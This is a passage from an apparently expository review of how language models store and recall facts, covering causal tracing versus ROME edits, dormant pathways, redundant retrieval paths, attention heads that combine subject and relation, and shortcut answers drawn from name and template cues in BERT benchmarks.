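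Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input, since changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, made little difference. Noise alone can't be enough, however, because the improvement almost disappeared with ROME. The stronger relationship may also have nothing to do with storage. Both procedures have to compensate for a damaged name, so they may work best in the layers where the damage is easiest to repair.

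### Carrying information and supplying it

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing locates where representations carry a fact, which is a different question from where editing best changes the model's output. If the mismatch were mainly due to the different inputs and targets, fact forcing should have removed most of it, but it removed very little. However, fact forcing still left one difference between the methods, since tracing replaces activations and editing changes weights.

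In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested weights more directly. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts, such as which real actors starred together in a made-up film. They then ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at selected token positions. Switching weights shows where the newly learned weights have to operate, whereas restoring a hidden state also brings in the computation of all the layers below it.

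Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt almost fully recovered the new facts. Using them everywhere except those two positions recovered almost none. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five most probable tokens. For some models and sentence templates, one of the two positions was enough. At the last token, the models relied partly on MLP layers near the end of the network that had learned the specific relations.

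These results give the end of the prompt a larger role than Meng and colleagues' hypothesis does. In that hypothesis, attention there only has to copy an answer that the middle layers have already found. The results also support separating the question of which states carry a fact from that of which weights supply it. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which aims to remove information about particular people from models that process images and text, uses weight transplants alongside tracing for this reason. But a model may store facts from brief fine-tuning differently from those it learned in its original training, and Nief and colleagues didn't test whether the locations they found predict where edits succeed.

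### Overriding a fact from another layer

An edit may also work by overriding information that the model stores elsewhere. Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this puzzling because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, and they left the question for others to investigate.

In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example of what overriding might look like. They converted GPT-2 XL's hidden states into token scores after each layer, using the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, the first token related to South Africa to reach the top ten was "Cape" at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. The edited answer thus seems to bypass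 much of the processing that the original answer goes through. This is only one example, but it fits Holmov and colleagues' finding that edits insert an unusually strong signal that suppresses the original fact.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an edit can succeed in a layer that played no part in recalling the fact. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600, so changes to its input in at least 4,800 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output.

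Suppose we describe a layer's activations with two coordinates. The output matrix ignores the first. The second would push the model towards "Rome", but is normally zero for both the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Let the Eiffel Tower's activation be $(-1,0)$ and the Colosseum's $(1,0)$. Replacing the first with the second has no effect on the output. But suppose we copy only the part that lies along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections of the two activations onto $v$ are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the result is

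$$(-1,0) + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the layer pushes the model towards "Rome", although neither landmark normally makes the layer do this. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL. Copying activations along directions found by optimization often made the model give the answer for another landmark, while copying a layer's entire activation had almost no effect. When they removed the part of each direction that the output matrix ignores, the change in the answer disappeared too.

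They also showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 closely resembles an intervention of this kind. Without the ignored part, their approximations of ROME's edits lost nearly all their effect, and every rewrite score fell below 0.001. In a separate task that involved completing sentences with names, they found effective directions even after replacing an MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

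On this account, an edit can succeed at any layer whose activations distinguish the subject and whose output can still affect the answer. That would explain why edits to GPT-J worked at nearly every layer but failed at the last. It is the best-supported explanation for why ROME can change an answer at so many layers, but the close resemblance begins at layer 20, just above the layer that ROME usually edits. Makelov and colleagues also didn't test paraphrases or related facts, so their account doesn't explain why edits generalize better in some layers than in others.

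### Facts spread over several layers

Hase and colleagues found that tracing was no better at predicting edit success for the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces. For these facts, at most three layers besides the peak had at least half of its effect, and tracing added only 0.002 to an $R^2$ of 0.927. Tracing could fail to predict where editing works because many layers each contribute part of a fact, so that an edit to almost any of them would affect some of it. But if concentrated traces indicate concentrated storage, this can't be the whole explanation.

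Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how many layers need to process a subject's name before the model can answer. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, keeping only prompts for which the model correctly predicted a single-token answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the procedure works as follows:

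1. They copy the state of the name after some layer into all higher layers, so that the name receives no further processing. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" becomes the upper limit of the search.
2. They run the same prompt with Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", and save the states at his name.
3. They feed Merkel's initial token vectors directly into a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with Gates's states. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. They look for the longest jump that works.
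4. They repeat this from the layer they have reached until the name needs no more processing.

The remaining layers form what they call a minimal path. To look for an alternative path, they repeat the search without the upper limit from the first step. The path lengths in the table count the initial token vectors as one layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
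| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Mean final layer of main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean final layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

In about a third of prompts, they could also build a working path by joining the early steps of the main path to later steps of the alternative.

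Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts in a distributed and redundant way. They suggest that an edit works by changing a necessary stage of the computation, which needn't be where the fact is stored. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by editing the models. A layer can be necessary without holding any part of the fact, for instance if it only combines "Angela" and "Merkel" into one name. The experiment is therefore better evidence for distributed processing than for distributed storage. In Llama, two thirds of the main paths are just the first few layers, with none skipped.

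The alternative paths show what the models can do under intervention, but Hochman and colleagues caution that the models may not use these deeper layers in normal runs, and that the paths could be leftovers from training. The paths' location also depends on the method. When the researchers filled skipped layers with an earlier state of Merkel's name instead of Gates's, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, almost four layers later. That is still only a little past the middle of the model's 32 layers. If GPT-J is similar, such paths can't easily explain why edits still worked at layer 25 of 28, where an override seems more likely.

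### Locations that change with the wording

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, argue that locations often belong to a particular question and not to the fact. They used attribution methods, which estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to an answer, to find the "knowledge neurons" for several wordings of the same fact. They then calculated a consistency score:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

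Changing "has the position of" to "holds the position of" had little effect on which neurons were active for the fact that Suleiman I was a shah, but it produced a different set for the fact that the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor. In Llama 3 8B, three attribution methods all classified 77% of facts as inconsistent, compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, and even the facts classified as consistent in Llama 3 had average scores below 0.2.

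Chen and colleagues then set the weights for one wording's neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, this erasure scored 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on other wordings to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues propose that attention selects different neurons for different questions. Part of their evidence is that suppressing strong attention scores lowered the activity of the neurons found for a question much more than that of other neurons.

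The layer where a trace peaks can also change with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues found that the trace for the Eiffel Tower's location peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, the peaks were at layers 18 and 14 for two wordings. They tried only a few facts and say that the variation needs a proper study.

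However, wording can't be the main reason for the mismatch in GPT-J, because Hase and colleagues used the same prompt to trace each fact and calculate its rewrite score. The wording explanation also fits poorly with ROME's success on paraphrases. In the Ahlhaus example, both wordings begin with the same name, so the activations at the name are identical. The changes in neuron activity must therefore occur at later positions, whereas ROME and the early tracing peak both concern the name. The instability does suggest that the exact peak of a single trace is too unreliable to treat as a fixed location for the fact.

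### What a successful edit shows about its location

Researchers often test a claim about location by editing the place in question and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. How much this shows depends on whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere. In terms of probability, success supports the claim only to the extent that

$$\frac{P(\text{edit succeeds} \mid \text{fact stored here})}{P(\text{edit succeeds} \mid \text{fact stored elsewhere})}$$

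is greater than 1. Suppose we treat ROME's rewrite score in GPT-J as a success rate, and assume that it is at least 96% at any layer but the last, wherever the fact is stored. The ratio is then at most $1/0.96$, or about 1.04, so a successful rewrite should hardly change anyone's mind.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) shows the problem with a different behaviour, truthfulness. It tests Alpaca 7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each head to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and added a vector to the output of each of those heads. This made the model more truthful, and it worked much better than doing the same at 16 randomly chosen heads.

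That is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it seems, because the vectors came from the same activations as the probes. A head with a poor probe probably also received a poor vector. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* makes a fairer comparison by training the best rank-one edit for any set of heads. This edit worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as training all the heads did, and it often worked just as well at 16 random heads.

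Of 24 heads chosen at random, there were five where editing that head alone was as effective as training all of them, and none of the five had an accurate probe. Edits to the other 19 were less effective, so the location of an edit still matters. But a successful edit can't identify a single location of truthfulness if edits to several unrelated heads would also succeed. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank the answers it is given.

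Truthfulness is a much broader behaviour than completing a sentence about the Space Needle, and a model may have more ways to produce it. For both, however, an edit supports a claim about location only if it outperforms equally well-optimized edits elsewhere. For facts in GPT-J, ROME edits did not work better where the tracing effect was large.

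## How subject and relation combine into an answer

Editing experiments show which changes can alter an answer, but not how a model normally produces it. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine what it computes at the subject's name with what the rest of the prompt asks for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J do this, and described three steps:

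1. **Enrichment.** In the early and middle layers, MLP layers add information about Beats Music to the hidden state at the last subject token.
2. **Relation propagation.** Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last position of the prompt.
3. **Attribute extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position read the subject's state and write the requested attribute, "Apple".

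The first step fits the early peak in causal tracing, and the third fits the late one.

For each model, Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model had completed correctly. Their set for GPT-2 XL appears to be the one in which Saynova and colleagues flagged many possible shortcuts, so their averaged results may mix recall of stored facts with correct guesses.

### Attention knockout

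Anything about Beats Music that reaches the end of the prompt must arrive through attention. To find out when it arrives, Geva and colleagues cut the connections, a method they call attention knockout. An attention head at position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. Setting $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ makes the weight zero and shares it out among the other positions. They did this in every head at once, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could otherwise cross in the next.

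Stopping the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. But knockout can miss indirect routes. If "owned" has already picked up information from "Music" in a lower layer, the last position can still get that information from "owned".

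A later experiment in *Paths Not Taken* (2025) supports the general picture. It used relation tokens marked by hand, whereas Geva and colleagues had counted every token outside the subject, except the last, as the relation. With prompts in English and other languages, blocking either the subject or the relation did the most damage in layers 10 to 20.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the order more directly by copying the hidden state at the last position from one prompt to another. For example, if the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France, copying a middle-layer state from a prompt about the language of France makes the model answer "French". Copying from a prompt about the capital of Japan produces "Tokyo" only in later layers. In four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, copying changed the relation 10 to 16 layers earlier than it changed the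 subject, counting from the layer where each reached a 40% success rate. With a 50% threshold, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers, but the order stays the same. Most of the eight kinds of prompt tested things like plurals and past tenses rather than facts like capitals.

### What enrichment adds to the subject

To see what the subject's state contains, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that normally turns the model's final state into logits. This technique, called the logit lens, ranks all vocabulary tokens for any hidden state. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the highest-ranked tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

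They measured this with an attributes rate. Let $T$ be the 50 highest-ranked tokens and $A_s$ the words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, without common words and word fragments. Then

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

At the last subject token, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50%. The rate for the average of the subject's initial token vectors is only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of these associations must come from the layers. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP outputs at the last subject token lowered the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Early attention matters more in the Qwen-based models that Choe and colleagues studied.

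A high attributes rate doesn't show that the model has retrieved facts about the individual. The measure counts any word that appears in a paragraph about the subject, and the tokens for Sukarno look as much like general associations with Southeast Asia as biographical facts. A rule that connects Indonesian-looking names with Indonesia would also raise the rate. Geva and colleagues caution that the logit lens only approximates what a state contains, especially in early layers.

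### Extraction and the facts in attention heads

Geva and colleagues then applied the logit lens to what each attention layer adds at the last position. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, the top token in at least one layer's attention output was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention rate to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it to 31.5%, so extraction normally needs both.

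When the answer ranked first in the attention output, its average logit-lens rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, so attention was not simply copying the subject's highest-ranked attribute. Enrichment also mattered, since giving the attention layers an early version of the subject's state lowered the extraction rate by up to half.

The weights of the attention heads also seem to hold some of the associations. A head multiplies whatever it reads by a matrix, here called $W_{VO}$. If the columns of $E$ are the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, then

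$$G = E^{T} W_{VO}\, E$$

is a table with one score for each pair of input and output tokens. Geva and colleagues checked whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring outputs for any token in the subject's name. They found a head with such a mapping in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently used heads held hundreds each.

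This counts against the view that MLP layers store facts and attention only moves them. But a head can pass the check on a single token of the name, so one that maps an Italian first name to "Italian" would count as holding a fact about everyone with that name. The table also uses the initial token vectors, whereas the heads read enriched states.

### Separate contributions that add up

According to Geva and colleagues, the last position uses the relation to pick one attribute out of many. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of factual recall doesn't require this selection. Several parts of the model independently raise the correct answer's logit, and their combined contributions can make it the highest even if no part would do so alone.

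They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their method, direct logit attribution, works because the final hidden state is the sum of everything the layers have added. Apart from a rescaling, the step from this state to the logits is linear, so each part of the model contributes a definite amount to each logit. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so they could also divide its contribution between the subject and the relation.

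Let $d_h^S$ and $d_h^R$ be the amounts that head $h$ adds to the correct object's logit from the subject tokens and the relation tokens, averaged over prompts with the same relation. They define a relation head by

$$\frac{d_h^R}{d_h^S} > 10$$

A head is a subject head if the inverse ratio exceeds 10, and the heads in between are mixed heads. Chughtai and colleagues admit that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

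Subject heads extract attributes of the subject even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one raises the logit for "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the logits of many typical answers to the question, such as countries, in much the same proportions for every subject. Mixed heads do both. In the Colosseum prompt, one added 0.96 to the logit for "Italy" from the subject tokens and 0.30 from the relation tokens. The MLP layers at the last position behave like relation heads. They raise the logits of the typical answers but don't raise the correct one more than the others.

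These heads work in one direction, from a subject to its attributes. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this partly explains why models that learn "A is B" often fail to complete "B is" with "A".

#### Do relation heads depend on the subject?

A head that attends only to the relation tokens could still depend on the subject, because earlier layers may have moved information about the subject to those token positions. Chughtai and colleagues tested this on pairs of prompts with the same relation but different subjects, replacing the outputs of the top five relation heads in one run with those from the other. If the outputs carried information about the subject, the swap should weaken the correct answer. For prompts about sports, it did not on average. For prompts about countries, the correct answer's probability did not fall either, although its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

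In the larger Pythia-6.9B, however, one relation head favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation tokens. When the researchers stopped those tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. A high attribution ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that a head's output is independent of the subject. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to have more sophisticated mechanisms.

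#### How much each part matters

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These percentages exclude several parts of the model that lowered the logit. They are shares of the logit itself, not of its lead over other answers. A relation head that adds equally to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain" does not help the model choose between them, but it does help the model choose "Italy" over "Rome".

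Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The table shows their average losses converted back into probabilities, so each value is a geometric mean.

| Relation | Nothing removed | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
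| Is in the country of | 60% | 17% | 1.6% | 8.9% | 21% |
| Plays the sport of | 51% | 45% | 9.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Is a professor at the university of | 54% | 24% | 2.4% | 33% | 0.6% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 20% | 1.0% | 17% | 6.7% | 1.0% |

Every group matters for some relations, but the groups' relative importance varies widely by relation. There are only 106 prompts in total, so the figures for a single relation are based on about ten subjects.

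### A sum with invented numbers

Suppose we divide the logits for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" into one part that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the relation. The numbers are invented.

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rome | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The subject alone favours "Rome" and the relation alone favours "France". "Italy" comes first in neither column but wins on the total by 2.

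If the prompt is about the city instead, the subject's contribution stays the same, but the relation might add 4 to "Paris", 3 to "Rome" and nothing to "Italy". The totals are 7 for "Rome", 4 for "Paris" and 3 for "Italy". The model again answers correctly, though no part of it has used the question to look up a particular fact about the Colosseum.

The sum can also produce results that look like selection. In one experiment, Agarwal copied a state from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. When the state was copied in the middle layers, the model usually answered "French", as if it had applied the new relation to the old subject. This would happen if the copied state were a query that retrieves France's language, but also if it only raised the logits of languages in general while other heads raised the logits of everything connected with France.

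### Heads that move the main attribute

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) looked for selection in individual heads. They trained a second model to generate texts that produce nearly the same activation as the one being studied. The activation probably encodes whatever those texts have in common. If a head's output hardly changes whether a sentence about Nokia concerns its owner, products or location, that output encodes Nokia but not the question.

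They applied this to 25 attention heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL that often contributed to factual answers. Some heads nearly always passed on the relation, some nearly always passed on information about the subject, and others switched between the two. The heads that passed on subject information tended to move the subject's most important attribute, whether or not the prompt called for it. For one soccer player, a head passed on "soccer", the right answer. But the text with the closest activation was a question about what language someone speaks, so the head would have passed on "soccer" there too. In another prompt, about who owned a product, a head passed on only that the product had to do with audio.

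Different heads sometimes moved different attributes of the same subject. For the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head moved his profession and another moved something about his nationality or language. One head generally tended to move nationality and language, but Huang and colleagues found no clear link between the attribute requested in a prompt and the one a head moved.

Huang and colleagues suggest that separate contributions from different heads could explain the extraction events that Geva and colleagues observed. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of a whole attention layer, which sums many heads. The requested attribute could rank first in that sum even if some heads contributed only the subject's attributes and others only typical answers to the question. This is a good objection to treating those events as proof of selection. Selection may still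 occur, because Huang and colleagues examined only 25 heads and warn that other heads or models may work differently.

### When a sum counts as recall

The main attribute is enough when it is the one the prompt asks for. The British musician Paul McCartney was born in Britain, while Freddie Mercury, also a British musician, was born in Zanzibar, now part of Tanzania. Using invented numbers again, "was born in the country of" might add 3 to "Britain" and 2 to "Tanzania". McCartney's name would add 4 to "Britain" and nothing to "Tanzania", while Mercury's would add 4 to "Britain" and 1 to "Tanzania".

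"Britain" wins by 7 to 2 for McCartney and by 7 to 3 for Mercury. The first answer is right and the second is wrong, but in both cases the model gave the country most strongly connected with the person. If we saw only the question about McCartney, we might conclude that the model had recalled his country of birth.

Changing the numbers could fix the answer for Mercury, but a purely additive model can't get every such case right. Let $L(s,r)$ be the lead of "Britain" over "Tanzania" for subject $s$ and relation $r$. If the two parts are independent, then

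$$L(s,r) = F(s) + G(r)$$

so changing the relation from birth to citizenship changes the lead by the same amount for every subject. For Mercury, who was a British citizen, the lead has to be negative for birth and positive for citizenship, so it must rise. For someone born in Britain who holds only Tanzanian citizenship, it has to fall. No choice of $F$ and $G$ can do both. A model that answers all four questions correctly must have some contribution that depends on the subject and the relation together.

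Chughtai and colleagues don't claim that models are additive in this strict sense. They found a few subject heads whose attention depends on the question, including one that attends more strongly to the subject when the answer should be a country or city. Such a head could distinguish a question about countries from one about sports, but it wouldn't help with Mercury, since questions about birth and citizenship both have countries as answers.

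A model can answer "Italy" for the Colosseum by adding up separate parts, one of which is an association between the Colosseum and Italy. If the model would answer "France" without that association, its answer depends on something it has learned about the Colosseum, and it seems reasonable to call that recall. Strictly, the association is less than the whole fact because it leaves out the relation. But a building stands in only one country, so knowing that Italy is the country connected with the Colosseum is almost the same as knowing where it is.

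A correct answer is weaker evidence of recall when the subject can be connected with several objects of the same kind. A model that gives "Britain" for McCartney's birthplace may have stored that he is British without storing where he was born. In that case it is using a shortcut, though its answer still depends on real information about him. If the relation's contribution alone ranks the right answer first, the model hasn't recalled anything about the subject.

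### Selection in newer models

To answer a question about Mercury's birthplace, a model needs more than his main country; it must select among similar attributes. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, provide some indirect evidence that newer models can do this. In four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish five relations, using five examples of each. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time when given what all the attention heads output just before the answer, and about 65% of the time when given only what the heads took from the subject's last token. Chance was 20%.

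What attention heads read from the subject varies with the relation, but this may not be because the heads use the relation to select information. The kind of subject can already hint at the relation, since a prompt might ask about a person's children but not a river's. The prompts also showed the whole sentence with blanks before asking the model to fill them in, so the model's internal state at the subject could already reflect the relation.

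*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* uses prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is "Real Madrid" for 2010 and "Juventus" for 2020. In all four models, changing the relation altered which heads attended to the last subject token much more than changing the year did. The researchers picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and removed what these heads read from the subject. This changed the model's top prediction in 52–67% of prompts. Removing equally large contributions from randomly chosen heads changed it in only 8–12%.

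This is evidence against the idea that heads read the subject the same way for every question. But removing everything the selected heads read from the subject shows only that these heads matter. To show that the relation makes them retrieve the right attribute, one would have to give them the attention weights from a different question and see whether the answer changes to match that question.

Comparing years is a better test of whether a model can go beyond a main attribute, since both answers are clubs of Ronaldo's. When the researchers copied the state at the last subject token from one year's run to another's, the logit of the first year's object rose and that of the second year's fell, while other objects from the same subject's history barely changed. A general "year" signal, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the state already combined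 the subject with the year. Its contribution roughly adds to what the last position receives directly from the year, but the sum can still contain more than independent facts about each.

The study included only cases in which the model was right about at least two years with different answers. The results therefore show that models can distinguish between similar attributes of a subject, but not how often they do. The year also came before the name in every prompt, so the subject's state could depend on the year. By contrast, in "Freddie Mercury was born in", the words that rule out "Britain" come after the name, so the model can only use them at later positions.

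## Right answers from names and templates

A model that answers "Britain" when asked for Paul McCartney's birthplace at least uses something it has learned about him. A model can answer other questions correctly without any information about the subject, by guessing from the spelling of a name or the wording of the question.

### Cues in the name

Petroni and colleagues had suggested that a model like BERT might serve as a store of facts. In *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) compared BERT to a friend taking a quiz. The friend is asked for the native languages of two French actors, answers French for Jean Marais and Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, and gets half marks just by judging where the names come from. BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two main versions, gave the same two answers. For two other French actors, Orane Demazis and Kad Merad, it answered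 Albanian and Kurdish.

To find out how much such cues had helped BERT, the team used two filters to remove facts from LAMA:

- The string match filter deletes a fact if the answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 81% of the facts about manufacturers and 24% of those about capitals.
- The person name filter has BERT complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language:" for each part of a person's name. If the right answer is among BERT's top three for any part, the filter deletes the fact. The team used versions of this for native languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death.

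BERT's average precision was 5 to 10 percentage points lower on the remaining facts. This shows that BERT did better on the guessable facts than on the others, but not that it guessed them. The filter deletes the fact about Jean Marais whether or not BERT learned anything about him, so we can't infer from the drop how many of the original right answers were guesses.

In another experiment, Poerner and colleagues hid the spelling of names from BERT by replacing each name's tokens with a single vector for that person or thing, taken from a separate model trained on Wikipedia's text and links. BERT's weights stayed the same. With these vectors, it answered "French" for all four actors, and removing guessable facts hurt its performance less than it hurt ordinary BERT's. It tended to do worse than ordinary BERT on relations where the name often contains the answer, evidently because ordinary BERT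 had been using the spelling. But the new vectors brought in information from Wikipedia, so the improved answers don't show that BERT had already stored the actors' native language.

### Cues in the template

Some answers depend more on the question than on the name in it. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested BERT-large on a new dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as the main part of LAMA. A few common answers account for many of the facts in LAMA, whereas in WIKI-UNI every possible answer within a relation is correct equally often.

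| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions covered by BERT's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT's precision | 30.4% | 16.5% |

Cao and colleagues found that BERT repeatedly gave a small set of answers, even when the correct answers were spread evenly. They then replaced the subject's name with a blank, leaving only the template. In more than half of the relations, the answers BERT favoured without the name correlated at over 0.6 with its answers to the full questions in WIKI-UNI. Cao and colleagues call this guided guessing, in which BERT draws likely answers from the template and the subject only moderately influences its choice.

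They also examined templates that other researchers had found by searching for wordings that raised BERT's score. Some of these have little to do with the relation being tested. For citizenship, "X returned to Y" scored 43.6% and "X is Y citizen" scored 0%. For the place where someone worked, "X was born in Y" scored 40.3% and "X used to work in Y" scored 11.0%. On average, the better a kind of template scored, the more closely BERT's answers without a subject matched the distribution of correct answers in LAMA. The high-scoring templates may therefore have worked by steering BERT toward answers that are common in the test, whereas Petroni and colleagues had treated a better template as a way to draw out more knowledge.

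However, the template can't account for most of BERT's correct answers on WIKI-UNI. A model that ignored the subject would give the same answer to every question about a relation, so it would be right only as often as that answer is correct. The most common correct answer covers an average of 22.0% of the facts in LAMA but only 1.7% in WIKI-UNI. BERT's score of 16.5% on WIKI-UNI is almost ten times as high, so most of its correct answers there must have depended on the subject, whether through a stored fact or a cue in the name. BERT's lower score on WIKI-UNI may also be partly due to the dataset's many less common answers, which would have appeared less often in BERT's training data.

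### Right answers to facts missing from the training text

If a model correctly answers a question whose answer was never in its training text, it can't have memorized that answer. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for such cases in multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. They took their questions from an existing version of LAMA in 53 languages. They treated a fact as absent if they found no passage mentioning both its subject and its object in the Wikipedia text for the question's language.

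Many of the absent facts that the model got right were easy to guess. In some, the subject and object share part of a name, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega". In others, the name suggests a language, country or religion, as in "The native language of Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean". One of the Czech examples is that Danielle Darrieux's native language is French, which Liu and colleagues later overwrote in Llama 3.

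Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model probably learned the remaining facts in one language and transferred them to another. One of these facts is that the series *Crime & Punishment* originally aired on NBC. But their rule for name cues covers only five relations, and birthplace isn't among them, so the remaining facts include the births of Aleksandar Novaković in Belgrade and Surinder Khanna in Delhi. In both cases, the name suggests a country and the answer is one of that country's best-known cities. The remaining facts also include Tirana as the capital of the People's Socialist Republic of Albania, which a model could infer from the capital of present-day Albania.

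The opposite mistake is also possible. The model could have read about Darrieux's native language in French and transferred it to Czech, so the answer would have come from a stored fact. The search for absent facts also relied on exact matches and left out lists and tables. It classified London as the capital of the United Kingdom as absent from the Afrikaans Wikipedia, which seems more likely to be a failed match than a real gap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't give precise quantities, but their examples show that a model could get many answers right by learning only which names belong to which countries.

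### Changing the name but not the person

The reverse test refers to the same person without using the familiar name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia's redirects, which lead readers from alternative names and misspellings to the right article. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-4o mini, on 14,672 facts.

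Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player but called him an actor when the question spelled his name "Stan Covaleski". "Actor" may be the occupation that the question suggests when the model does not recognize the name. Pythia got the sport of the footballer José García Castro wrong but answered correctly when the question called him Pepillo II. Across all the models, small changes in spelling affected answers less than aliases and abbreviations did.

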